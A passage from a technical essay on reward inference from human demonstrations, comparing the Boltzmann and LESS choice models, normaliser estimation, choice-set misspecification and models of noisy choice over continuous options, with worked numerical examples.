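If she takes a right-hand path, the odds shift towards "values right" by a factor of 29.7/25.0, or 1.19, under Boltzmann and by 24.4/16.7, or 1.46, under LESS. If she goes left, they shift towards "indifferent" by a factor of 2.29 under Boltzmann and 1.86 under LESS. Bobu and colleagues call Boltzmann's smaller shift after a right-hand choice under-learning, and its larger shift after a left-hand choice over-learning. Both errors arise because a Boltzmann observer expects even an indifferent person to go right three times out of four, so it treats a right-hand choice as weak evidence of a preference and a left-hand choice as strong evidence against one.

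Both errors grow with the number of near-duplicates:

| Right-hand paths listed | Shift towards "values right" after a right choice | Shift towards "indifferent" after a left choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 2.56 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 2.70 |

These figures are for the Boltzmann model. LESS gives the figures in the first row no matter how many times the observer lists the right-hand path. A Boltzmann observer who lists that path a hundred times learns almost nothing from seeing her go right.

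### The demonstration's own density cancels

It is natural to think that LESS gives a demonstration from a crowded region less weight as evidence, since it divides by the density there. But this division has no effect on the inference. Written out for one demonstration $\xi$, the posterior is

$$P(\theta\mid\xi) = \frac{P(\theta)\,e^{\beta R_\theta(\xi)}\big/\bigl(D(\xi)\,Z(\theta)\bigr)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,e^{\beta R_{\theta'}(\xi)}\big/\bigl(D(\xi)\,Z(\theta')\bigr)}.$$

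The factor $D(\xi)$ is the same for every candidate reward, so it cancels. The two models therefore differ only in their normalisers. Write $Z_B$ for the Boltzmann normaliser and $Z_L$ for that of LESS. Switching from Boltzmann to LESS multiplies the odds of $\theta_1$ against $\theta_2$ by

$$\left(\frac{Z_B(\theta_1)/Z_B(\theta_2)}{Z_L(\theta_1)/Z_L(\theta_2)}\right)^{K},$$

which depends on how many demonstrations there are but not on what the person did in them.

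For the walker, the Boltzmann normaliser is 9.15 if she values right and 4 if she is indifferent, a ratio of 2.29. The LESS normalisers are 3.72 and 2, a ratio of 1.86. Switching from Boltzmann to LESS therefore multiplies the odds that she values right by $2.29/1.86 = 1.23$, whichever way she goes. The odds rise from 1.19 to 1.46 when she goes right, and from 1/2.29 to 1/1.86 when she goes left. Boltzmann under-learns in the first case and over-learns in the second because of the same error, a constant bias against any reward that favours the crowded region.

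### Do demonstrations in sparse regions dominate?

Bobu and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to where the demonstrations lie, and illustrate this with two sets of simulated demonstrations in a grid world with two objects. When the demonstrations lay in a crowded region of feature space, LESS confidently inferred the true reward, while the Boltzmann observer remained uncertain. In the other set, two trajectories passed fairly close to the lower object, in a somewhat crowded region, and the rest stayed far from both objects, in a sparse region. LESS was split between "avoid both objects" and "avoid only the upper one". The Boltzmann observer inferred "avoid both objects", which happened to be correct. Bobu and colleagues conclude that it had learned mostly from the trajectories in the sparse region and had given the other two almost no weight.

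The formula does not support that conclusion. If the reward is linear in features, the posterior is

$$P(\theta\mid\text{demonstrations}) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,\frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\,\theta\cdot\sum_k\phi(\xi_k)\bigr)}{Z(\theta)^K},$$

so on a given menu the demonstrations affect it only through their number and the sum of their feature vectors. Imagine a menu of twelve paths on which the only feature is distance from the table. One path touches the table, ten pass at 1 metre and one passes at 2 metres. One observer sees two walks at 1 metre, where the menu is crowded. Another sees one walk that touches the table and one at 2 metres, where it is sparse. Both have seen two walks with distances that add up to 2 metres, so both reach the same posterior, whether they use Boltzmann or LESS.

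The corrected model changes which rewards the normaliser penalises. In the grid world, the Boltzmann normaliser penalises "avoid only the upper object" because this reward favours more of the crowded region than "avoid both" does. The penalty would have been the same if all the demonstrations had stayed far from both objects.

A Boltzmann observer counts every demonstration in a pooled set equally, but the result can still look as if one sparse demonstration had dominated. Suppose the walker goes right three times and left once. The odds of "values right" are 0.73 to 1 under Boltzmann and 1.68 to 1 under LESS. The Boltzmann odds are below even because this is exactly the split that model expects from an indifferent person choosing among three right-hand paths and one left-hand path. If any value is allowed, the best-fitting value for the right side is 0 under Boltzmann and $\ln 3$, or 1.10,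 under LESS.

### Each model infers best from its own data

Bobu and colleagues compared the two models by simulating people in the grid world whose true rewards were known. These simulated people wanted to stay close to or far from each object. Using eight true rewards and 150 random seeds, they generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations with LESS and another 1,200 with Boltzmann. They ran both kinds of inference on every set and recorded how much probability each gave to the true reward and whether it ranked that reward first.

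On both measures, inference was better when it used the model that had generated the data (p < .001 in each comparison). Probability theory comes close to guaranteeing this result, because if the true reward is drawn from the observer's prior, no method can pick the right one more often than Bayes' rule with the correct choice model. The simulation is a useful check on the method, but it gives no evidence that people choose as LESS predicts. That evidence has to come from the online study, which was too small to be conclusive.

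The wrong model can do better on individual rewards. When LESS had generated the data, Boltzmann inference did better on at least one of the eight rewards, and the reverse also happened. For example, if the walker follows LESS and is indifferent, a Boltzmann observer gives the truth an average probability of 57.7 per cent after one choice, compared with 52.8 per cent for a LESS observer, because the Boltzmann observer's bias happens to favour indifference. If she values the right side instead, the Boltzmann observer gives the truth 47.9 per cent and the LESS observer 52.8 per cent.

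More data does not remove the bias. A walker who follows LESS and values the right side 1 more than the left goes right 73.1 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann observer expects 75 per cent from an indifferent person and 89.1 per cent from someone who values the right side as she does. Her rate is closer to the first figure, so as the choices accumulate, the Boltzmann observer becomes certain that she is indifferent, while a LESS observer becomes certain that she prefers the right side.

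### The seven-jointed arm

In the arm study, Bobu and colleagues collected real demonstrations from 12 people, who moved a seven-jointed robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug. The three tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, and away from the person's own body. For each demonstration, the researchers drew ten separate menus at each of five sizes, from 10 to 1,000 trajectories, and inferred a reward with each menu. The candidate rewards had three features: the distance that mattered in the task, one of the other two distances, and a measure of efficiency based on squared speeds.

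They then measured how much the ten posteriors disagreed by summing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between every pair. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the two are identical.

On the laptop task, the LESS posteriors disagreed less than the Boltzmann ones when the menu held 10, 30 or 100 trajectories (p < .001 for each), but there was no detectable difference at 300 or 1,000. LESS also did better on the table task. On the task of keeping the mug away from the body, however, the models differed significantly only at 1,000 trajectories. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations in that task were more ambiguous.

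When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 people's demonstrations for a task, the result reversed on the laptop task, where LESS was now the less consistent model, most clearly with the smallest menus. Both models became more consistent as the menus grew. They attribute this to sparse demonstrations, which they say dominate Boltzmann inference and steady the result because a pool of twelve nearly always contains some. This explanation cannot be right, because each demonstration's density cancels.

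A more likely explanation starts with the power of $K$ in the posterior, which compounds errors in the normalisers. If a small sample makes the ratio of two normalisers wrong by 10 per cent, the odds are wrong by 10 per cent after one demonstration and by a factor of 3.1 after twelve. How much such errors affect the KL divergence depends on how confident the posterior is. Two posteriors with log-odds of −1 and 1 between a pair of rewards have a divergence of 0.46. Log-odds of 7 and 13 are much further apart but give a divergence below 0.005, because both posteriors are almost certain of the same reward. If the pooled Boltzmann posterior was nearly certain and the LESS posterior was split between two rewards, as in the grid world, Boltzmann would score as the more consistent model whether or not it was right. Comparing the normalisers from the ten menus would test this.

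The study measured consistency rather than accuracy, so an observer who ignored the demonstrations and kept the prior would have scored perfectly. Bobu and colleagues say they had no access to the participants' true rewards, and they leave open whether the Boltzmann model is preferable when there are many varied demonstrations. But they had told participants what to do, so they could have roughly checked accuracy by counting how often each model inferred that someone told to avoid the laptop wanted to avoid it.

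### An uneven sampler or a person who groups paths

LESS may have been steadier on small menus because it corrects for uneven sampling, which is unrelated to how people choose. Ten random trajectories will contain accidental clusters, and dividing by density reduces the clusters' influence even if the person treats every path as distinct. Other methods can correct for uneven sampling without assuming anything about how people group paths.

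The standard method is importance weighting, which divides each term of the Boltzmann normaliser by the sampler's density $q(\xi)$ and so weights trajectories evenly. LESS divides by $D$ instead, and the two corrections agree only in some rooms. The next table compares the correct ratio of effective options on the right to those on the left with the ratio under each method. It assumes that LESS treats paths on the same side as fully similar.

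| Situation | Correct count | No correction | Importance weights | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides equally wide, sampler draws three right-hand paths for each left-hand one | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Right side three times as wide, even sampler, person groups paths by side | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Right side three times as wide, even sampler, person treats paths as distinct | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

An observer who believes the person groups paths and knows $q$ can apply both corrections. The densities become $D_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s(\phi_j,\phi_i)/q(\xi_i)$, and each term of the normaliser becomes $e^{\beta R_\theta(\xi_j)}/(q(\xi_j)D_j)$. LESS defines the density as an integral over all trajectories, and these weighted densities follow that definition more closely than densities from a raw sample do. The arm study compared LESS only with an uncorrected Boltzmann model. Adding an importance-weighted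 Boltzmann model would show how much of the gain in consistency came from correcting for uneven sampling.

### Estimating the normaliser

According to *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), estimating the normaliser is the main computational challenge of maximum-entropy IRL in large or continuous spaces. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the importance-weighted estimate is unbiased as long as the sampler can produce every trajectory. The best sampler draws trajectories in proportion to $e^{R_\theta(\xi)}$, which concentrates samples on the terms that contribute most, but it is hard to build and differs between candidate rewards. Guided cost learning, a method from 2016 that *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on, approximates this sampler by training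 a control policy alongside the reward and sampling from that policy.

*Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (2017) gives a formula for combining samples from several sources in one estimate. If sampler $k$ produces $n_k$ of the $n$ trajectories with density $p_k$, the formula divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the mixture $\sum_k (n_k/n)\,p_k(\xi)$. An observer could therefore combine random waypoints with small deformations of the demonstrations without overcounting the region around the demonstrations.

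Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, sort existing approaches into those that ignore the normaliser, those that sample it, and those that replace it with the largest exponentiated reward among the options. Their example is a robot that learns at what angle $s$ to hold a cup, from 0 (horizontal) to $\pi/2$ (vertical). It considers two candidate rewards, $-5(s+1)$, which favours horizontal, and $-(\pi/2 - s)$, which favours vertical. If the person holds the cup horizontally, then at $\beta=1$ and with equal priors, the exact normalisers give the first reward a probability of 95 per cent. Without them the probability is 3 per cent, because the first reward is lower than the second at every angle and the observer no longer compares each reward at the chosen angle with its values at other angles.

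The normaliser is safe to ignore only if it is the same for all candidate rewards. For linear rewards with weight vectors of length one, Hoegerman and Losey argue that this holds only when the feature vectors form a sphere centred on zero. But it also depends on how many trajectories lie in each direction. The normaliser varies between candidates if most trajectories on the sphere are crowded on one side, and it stays constant if trajectories are spread evenly over a disc. Real tasks rarely satisfy either condition.

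Using the maximum instead gives "horizontal" 83 per cent in the cup example. This approximation becomes more accurate as $\beta$ grows, since a near-perfect chooser's normaliser depends mostly on the best options. Near-duplicates also have no effect, because listing a path a hundred times does not change the maximum. However, the approximation drops the worse alternatives too. For the walker, the maximum is 1 if she is indifferent and $e$ if she values the right side, so a right-hand choice leaves the odds unchanged. The observer learns nothing from the choice, as happens under Boltzmann with an unlimited number of duplicates.

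Hoegerman and Losey prefer a method from statistics, double Metropolis–Hastings sampling, that avoids computing the normaliser. The program moves at random among candidate rewards. When it considers moving from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, it generates an artificial trajectory $\xi'$ from the choice model under $\theta'$. With one demonstration $\xi$, it accepts the move with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{P(\theta')}{P(\theta)}\cdot\frac{P(\xi\mid\theta')}{P(\xi\mid\theta)}\cdot\frac{P(\xi'\mid\theta)}{P(\xi'\mid\theta')}\right\}.$$

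Each normaliser now appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so both cancel. For several demonstrations, an exact version needs a separate artificial trajectory for each. The published algorithm approximates this by generating a single artificial trajectory and counting it repeatedly.

The new method still had the lowest error in three simulated tasks, each with 100 simulated people who gave three demonstrations. In a study with 10 people who physically corrected a robot arm, the researchers could measure accuracy because they had shown each person the movement to teach and so knew the true reward. The new method had lower error than the alternatives (p < .001) when the robot treated successive corrections as connected. These results concern how well a program computes the Boltzmann posterior, not whether Boltzmann is the right model. The same sampler could compute the LESS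 posterior if the step that generates its artificial trajectories drew them from LESS, which would require taking densities into account.

### Menus close to the demonstration

Some methods avoid sampling the whole space by comparing a demonstration only with nearby trajectories. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) deforms the person's trajectory and trains a reward model to score the original above the deformed versions. This works well for details such as how smoothly an arm moves, but it can't reveal a preference that the original and all the deformed versions satisfy to the same degree.

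Suppose every alternative passes to the right of the table, as the demonstration did, and let $w$ be the weight on passing right. Then $e^{\beta w}$ multiplies the numerator and every term of the normaliser, so it cancels. The posterior for $w$ therefore equals the prior, however many such demonstrations the observer sees. LESS makes little difference with this set of alternatives, because alternatives well within one bandwidth of each other have nearly equal densities.

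Research on driving often uses a short list of candidate trajectories instead. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) generates a limited number of feasible trajectories and replaces the integral with a sum over them. The model then treats the designer's list as the driver's full set of options. If the list contained five ways of changing lane and one of staying in lane, a Boltzmann model would give changing lane a bonus of $\ln 5$, or 1.61 at $\beta=1$, and inference would understate how much drivers like changing lane by the same amount. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) needs fewer trajectories because it adjusts how much each one contributes to the normaliser. The adjustment is meant to represent the trajectory space better, not to model how people group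 paths.

### When the person had a different menu

So far we have assumed that the observer knows which options the person had and only has trouble counting them. The observer may also be wrong about what the options were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts with flashy packaging because she never notices the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

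They simulated such errors in four grid worlds containing patches of lava. The simulated person picked the best trajectory on her own menu, and the robot interpreted her choice using a different menu. The researchers measured regret, the reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the true menu.

| Robot's menu compared with the person's | Best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
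|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. The mean in the last row is large because of a few very high regrets, the worst being 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst trajectory on the robot's menu. In one example, she could only choose between two bad paths and picked the one with slightly less lava. All the robot's other options were shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that she preferred long paths with more lava. Freedman and colleagues recommend giving the robot a large menu, which is less likely to omit the person's worse alternatives.

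Jonnavittula and Losey recommend the opposite. They consider someone guiding a robot arm with a joystick as it carries a cup of coffee. Her best attempt still spills three quarters of the cup. If the robot's menu of options contains every movement the arm could make, it infers that she wants to spill coffee, because most of those movements spill less. They prove that when the person is perfectly rational, too large a menu can make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while with too small a menu the robot at worst learns nothing. Waiting for her to demonstrate everything she can do is impractical. If she can only tilt the cup or turn it over, and $\beta$ is 5, the chance that she turns it over at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent.

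Their robot therefore builds a menu from the demonstrations and from altered versions of them that are noisier, use fewer joystick inputs or change those inputs less often. Most of the altered versions spill more coffee than she did, so the robot infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright. In a study with 10 students and three tasks, this menu gave lower error and regret than a menu of all possible movements. The method assumes that the person tried her best. If she tilted the cup slightly on purpose and the altered versions tilt it more, the robot will still infer that she wanted it upright.

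The two pieces of advice apply to different situations. A large menu of options is informative when the person could have done the best thing and didn't, but the menu should exclude any options that were beyond her reach.

The results also conflict on whether robots with too small a menu are overconfident. Freedman and colleagues found that they tended to be, but Jonnavittula and Losey prove that they are underconfident. Similarity between options may explain the difference. Under the Boltzmann model, with one path on each side, a right-hand choice multiplies the walker's odds by 1.46. Adding two right-hand paths lowers this factor to 1.19, while adding two left-hand paths instead raises it to 1.90. A larger menu therefore weakens the inference if the new options resemble the chosen one and strengthens it if they don't. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof assumes that the person never errs and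 that no two trajectories have equal reward, so a new option can only rule rewards out.

### What a wrong model of the person costs

Assuming the wrong menu of options is one of many ways to misjudge a person. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared observers who knew how a person was irrational with observers who always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inference of the person's reward far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk towards a small nearby reward because she can't see the larger one beyond it, and a Boltzmann observer concludes that she doesn't value the larger one much.

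Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how the error in the inferred reward depends on the error in the choice model. Their first theorem is discouraging. When actions are continuous, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model and still lead to a reward that is badly wrong. The proof changes her behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The second theorem assumes that the log-probability of every action curves downwards in the reward weights by at least some amount $c$. Under that condition,

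$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\text{true behaviour}\,\|\,\text{model})\bigr],$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one.

Near-duplicates make a good test case because the distortion is systematic but not designed to do harm. When the walker values the right side at 1 and groups its three paths, a Boltzmann observer with plenty of data infers a value of $1-\ln 3$, or −0.10, so the squared error is 1.21. The KL divergence between her behaviour and the Boltzmann model is 0.098. If the candidate values run from −0.1 to 1, $c$ is about 0.097 and the bound is 2.0. The theorem holds, but it allows an error large enough to hide her preference completely, even though the model's predictions are off by only 16 percentage points.

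Hong and colleagues also tested the relation in grid worlds and in a game of landing a spacecraft. For the game, they trained a program to imitate human play using demonstrations from 10 people. As they moved the observer's model from near-optimal play towards this program, the error in the inferred reward fell, and small errors in the model never produced a terrible reward. This makes them optimistic that better models of people will lead to better inferred rewards.

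Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the choice model can cause very large errors in the reward. They measure the difference between two rewards with a distance that is zero only when both rank all courses of action identically. They consider the distance between weight vectors a poor measure of error. Weights of (−1, 3) and (−10, 30) are far apart but lead the walker's robot to the same plan, while (−0.01, 0.03) and (0.01, −0.03) are close together but lead to opposite plans. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data seldom provide, and leave it unclear when the curvature condition holds. Skalse and Abate's results cover finite sets of states and actions, so they do not address the choice of a base measure.

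*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that assuming the wrong $\beta$ amounts to rescaling the reward, provided the candidate rewards include the rescaled version. Otherwise, the error distorts the inferred reward in other ways. The grid-world experiments in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found, as did those of Ghosal and colleagues, that assuming too low a $\beta$ is safer than assuming too high a one. Miscounting near-duplicates is harder to correct than a wrong $\beta$, because it adds $\ln(n)/\beta$ to one group of options and not to the others. Rescaling can't remove this extra term, which can reverse which side the robot thinks the person prefers.

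A good fit to the data does not rule out such an error either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that, under the maximum-entropy model, any behaviour can be explained perfectly by some reward, as long as every action has some chance of occurring. If the person does not choose as the model assumes, that reward may not be hers.

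## Other models of noisy choice over a continuum

LESS changes only the base measure of the Boltzmann model. Other models start from different explanations of why choices vary. People may have habits, pay little attention, have tastes that shift from day to day, or make errors in carrying out the choice they intended. Each explanation has different implications for near-duplicate options, and some need no correction for them.

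### A habit in place of the base measure

Someone who has crossed the same room for years doesn't consider every path afresh each morning. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe a decision as a change from a prior distribution $p_0$, which is how the person would behave without thinking, to a final distribution $p$. The change takes effort. They assume that the cost of reaching an outcome depends only on its probability, adds up over successive steps, and is higher for less probable outcomes. Only a cost proportional to minus the logarithm of the probability meets these conditions. A person who weighs reward against this cost follows

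$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_b p_0(b)\,e^{\beta R(b)}}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ she follows her habit, and as $\beta$ grows her choice approaches the best option. She does not consider how much to think. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) treats this as a fundamental difference from theories in which an agent reasons about the resources its own reasoning uses.

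Suppose the walker habitually goes left half the time and divides the other half evenly among three right-hand paths. If all four paths are equally good, she goes left half the time at any $\beta$. The probability of choosing from a group of equally good paths is proportional to the group's total habit probability times $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the reward of each path. This holds however many paths the observer lists, so a group of $n$ paths no longer gets a bonus of $\ln(n)/\beta$.

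The formula does not determine how $p_0$ changes when a new path is added to the menu. If the new path's habit probability comes from its neighbours, near-duplicates cause no distortion. If it comes from every option in proportion, the odds between the left path and the original right-hand path stay fixed, and Debreu's problem returns. The modeller needs a theory of habits to choose between these rules.

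Ortega and Braun treat only finite sets, but the formula extends to a continuum if an integral replaces the sum. The base measure is then $p_0$, which describes the person, unlike waypoints or sampling density. An observer could estimate it from what she does when nothing is at stake.

Past behaviour is a riskier source. Suppose the walker has gone left nine times out of ten for years because the left side is shorter. An observer who treats this as her habit, then sees her go left nine times out of ten again, will infer that she has no preference between the sides, because the habit already includes her preference for the shorter one.

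### When the person decides what to notice

In rational inattention, the person's starting distribution is part of her own plan. She doesn't know today's rewards, but she knows how often each possible state of the world $\omega$ occurs, and finding out more costs her $\lambda$ per unit of information. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, show that her best plan gives

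$$P(a\mid\omega) = \frac{\nu(a)\,e^{R(a,\omega)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \nu(b)\,e^{R(b,\omega)/\lambda}},$$

where $\nu(a)$ is how often she takes option $a$ averaged over all states. The cost $\lambda$ plays the part of $1/\beta$, and $\nu$ that of $p_0$. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) explains the difference between the two theories: Ortega and Braun measure the cost of a decision from a given starting distribution, whereas here the cost depends on the average of the person's own choices.

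She chooses $\nu$ to maximise

$$f(\nu) = \sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,\ln\sum_a \nu(a)\,e^{R(a,\omega)/\lambda},$$

where $\mu(\omega)$ is the probability of each state. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, proves that the same result holds on continuous menus whenever $f$ has a maximum.

This function shows why exact duplicates don't affect the other options. If $b$ and $b'$ have the same reward in every state, they have the same exponential, so $f$ depends only on the sum $\nu(b)+\nu(b')$. Adding a duplicate only gives her more ways to divide that sum, so the best sum and the probability of every other option in every state stay the same. Matějka and McKay present this as an answer to Debreu's objection.

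Suppose each side of the table is clear on half of mornings, independently of the other. The reward is 1 for a clear side and 0 for a cluttered one, and $\lambda = 1$. If there is one path on each side, the walker goes left 73.1 per cent of the time on mornings when only the left is clear. If the observer lists three right-hand paths and the same clutter blocks all three, the figure is still 73.1 per cent, whereas the Boltzmann model gives 47.5 per cent.

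Options are similar here if their rewards rise and fall together. Two paths a centimetre apart can be dissimilar if one crosses a wet patch that the other misses. If each right-hand path has its own clutter, the four paths are interchangeable beforehand, the formula reduces to Boltzmann rationality, and she goes left 25 per cent of the time on average. If the right-hand paths share their clutter with probability one half and otherwise vary independently, she goes left on 39.7 per cent of mornings under the best plan.

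Adding an option can also make an existing one more popular, which cannot happen in any random-utility model. Suppose the left path is always worth 0.5. The cleaner is away on 35 per cent of mornings, and the right-hand path is worth 1 on those mornings and 0 otherwise. At $\lambda = 1$, checking for the cleaner isn't worth the effort, so the walker always goes left. Now add a shortcut through a side door that only the cleaner unlocks, worth 3 when the cleaner is in and −3 otherwise. Checking is now worthwhile, and the walker takes the right-hand path on 36 per cent of mornings.

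A rationally inattentive person choosing from a continuum may use only a few of the options. Matějka and Sims (2011), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*, show for a broad class of cases that the best actions can form a discrete set even when nothing else in the problem is discrete. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems*, add that such a person will often repeat exactly the same action when she faces the same problem again. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets* similarly finds that many options in finite menus typically receive no consideration.

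For example, suppose the best sideways position each morning is equally likely to be anywhere on the three metres of floor to the right of the table, and the walker loses one unit of reward per squared metre of error. If $\lambda$, the penalty on attention, is 1.5 or more, her best plan is to walk down the middle of that floor every day without looking. If $\lambda$ is slightly lower, she uses two lanes, one on each side of the middle. An observer who fits a Boltzmann density to her walks would wrongly conclude that she strongly dislikes the floor between the lanes. She avoids it only because working out which mornings suit it isn't worth the attention.

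Inferring rewards with this model is hard. The observer must know what the person believed before she looked. The best $\nu$ usually has no closed form and may not be unique, as Engh notes, so a program must search for it. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with a guess at $\nu$, computes the choice probabilities in each state, averages them over states, and uses the average as the next guess. Since $\nu$ depends on the rewards, the program must repeat the search for every candidate reward function. In LESS, the feature densities do not depend on the reward, so the program computes them only once.

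How the model measures information also matters. Hébert and Woodford find that the usual measure fails to predict behaviour in perceptual experiments, and propose costs based on which states are neighbours. In *Modeling information acquisition*, Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025) extend Matějka and McKay's conditions for the best plan to a wider family of costs. However, if the cost is flexible enough, choices reveal little about its source. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove that, for one given set of prior beliefs, rational inattention can produce the choice probabilities of any model that adds random shocks to rewards.

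### Random shocks on a continuum

With a finite menu, adding independent Gumbel shocks to each option's reward and choosing the option with the highest total produces the Boltzmann formula. This derivation fails on a continuum. The largest of $n$ shocks exceeds a single one by $\ln(n)/\beta$ on average, which at $\beta = 1$ is 6.9 for a thousand paths and 13.8 for a million. This gap grows without limit as $n$ increases, so a continuum of independent shocks leaves no best option to choose. Independent shocks are also implausible, because two nearly identical paths would get unrelated shocks.

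Continuous logit, which is the econometricians' name for the continuous Boltzmann model, avoids the first problem by taking the limit of the choice probabilities instead of the limit of the shocks. A Gumbel process supplies shocks that fit those probabilities. It gives each region $A$ of the menu a random best value, drawn from a Gumbel distribution with scale $1/\beta$ and location

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\int_A e^{\beta R(x)}\,d\mu(x),$$

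where $\mu$ is now the base measure. The best values of separate regions are independent. The probability that the best option lies in $A$ is then exactly the Boltzmann one. The random pool of job prospects rests on the same idea, and near-duplicates still count in full.

Neighbouring options should share their luck. In 1994 the economist John Dagsvik proposed modelling choice with max-stable processes, which are random functions that keep the same form when one takes the maximum of several independent copies. In a simple version, shocks of random size $\varepsilon_k$ land at random points $z_k$, and each one benefits every option near its landing point:

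$$U(x) = R(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\max_k\bigl[\varepsilon_k + \ln\kappa(x - z_k)\bigr].$$

The function $\kappa$ describes how the benefit fades with distance. The person chooses the option with the highest $U$. Exact duplicates receive the same shocks, so adding one doesn't change how likely the person is to choose any of the other options.

Suppose each shock is a patch of sunlight that benefits all paths within a window of width $w$ equally. A single path can benefit from a patch centred anywhere within a range of width $w$. A floor of width $L$ can benefit from a patch centred anywhere within a range of $L + w$. If all paths are equally good, the floor therefore counts as $(L + w)/w$ options. For the half-metre gap to the left of the table and the three metres of floor to the right, with no patch extending across the table, this gives:

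| Window width (m) | Gap counts as | Floor counts as | P(left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | very many | six times as many | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 22.2% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 27.3% |
| 3 | 1.17 | 2 | 36.8% |
| very large | 1 | 1 | 50.0% |

When both regions are several bandwidths wide, LESS with a bandwidth of about $0.85w$ gives almost the same answer as the shock model, because it also adds a constant to the width of each region. The two models differ when the menu contains bad paths. Under LESS, the path that clips the corner of the table makes the walker more likely to go left. In the shock model, that path almost never has the highest $U$, so it takes almost no probability from the other paths, and it can never make another path more likely.

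Continuous cross-nested logit is a related repair, which Lemp, Kockelman and Damien proposed in 2010 for the time at which travellers set out. Every moment $s$ is the centre of a group, and a departure time $t$ belongs to that group to a degree $\alpha(t,s)$ that fades as the two move apart. With a coefficient $\beta_n \ge \beta$ within groups,

$$p(t) = \int \frac{G(s)^{\beta/\beta_n}}{\int G(s')^{\beta/\beta_n}\,ds'}\cdot\frac{\alpha(t,s)\,e^{\beta_n R(t)}}{G(s)}\,ds, \qquad G(s) = \int \alpha(t,s)\,e^{\beta_n R(t)}\,dt.$$

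Suppose a city bans driving between 7:30 and 8:00. Under continuous logit, the displaced travellers spread over the rest of the day in proportion to how popular each time already was. Under the cross-nested model, more of them leave just before 7:30 or just after 8:00, as one would expect of people who have to be at work by nine.

If $\beta_n = \beta$ and every time has the same total membership, the formula reduces to continuous logit. If $\beta_n$ is very large and membership is all or nothing, it approaches the sunlight model. For the walker, a window of 0.5 m and $\beta/\beta_n = 1/2$ give a 17.4 per cent chance of going left, which lies between the two extremes of 14.3 and 22.2 per cent.

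Departure time is a single number, so a program can evaluate these integrals on a fine grid. The path of a seven-jointed arm has too many dimensions for a grid, so the modeller would have to sample both the paths and the centres of the groups, then repeat the calculation for every candidate reward.

### Aiming well and landing nearby

All the models so far place the noise in the choice. A person may instead choose perfectly and move imprecisely. If she aims at the best position $x^*$ and her hand or foot slips with standard deviation $\tau$, she lands at $x$ with density

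$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\tau\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x^*)^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

The reward affects only where the person aims, so adding near-duplicates to the menu has no effect unless one of them is better than the current target.

This model can be impossible to tell apart from Boltzmann rationality. If reward falls off as $-c(x-x^*)^2$, the Boltzmann density on an unbounded line is also a bell curve, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{2\beta c}$. With $c = 50$ per square metre and $\beta = 1$, that is 10 cm, so a person who chooses noisily has the same distribution of positions as one who chooses the best point but misses it with a standard deviation of 10 cm. An experimenter could separate the two by doubling the rewards, which shrinks the Boltzmann spread to about 7 cm but leaves the movement error at 10 cm, unless the higher stakes also make the person step more carefully.

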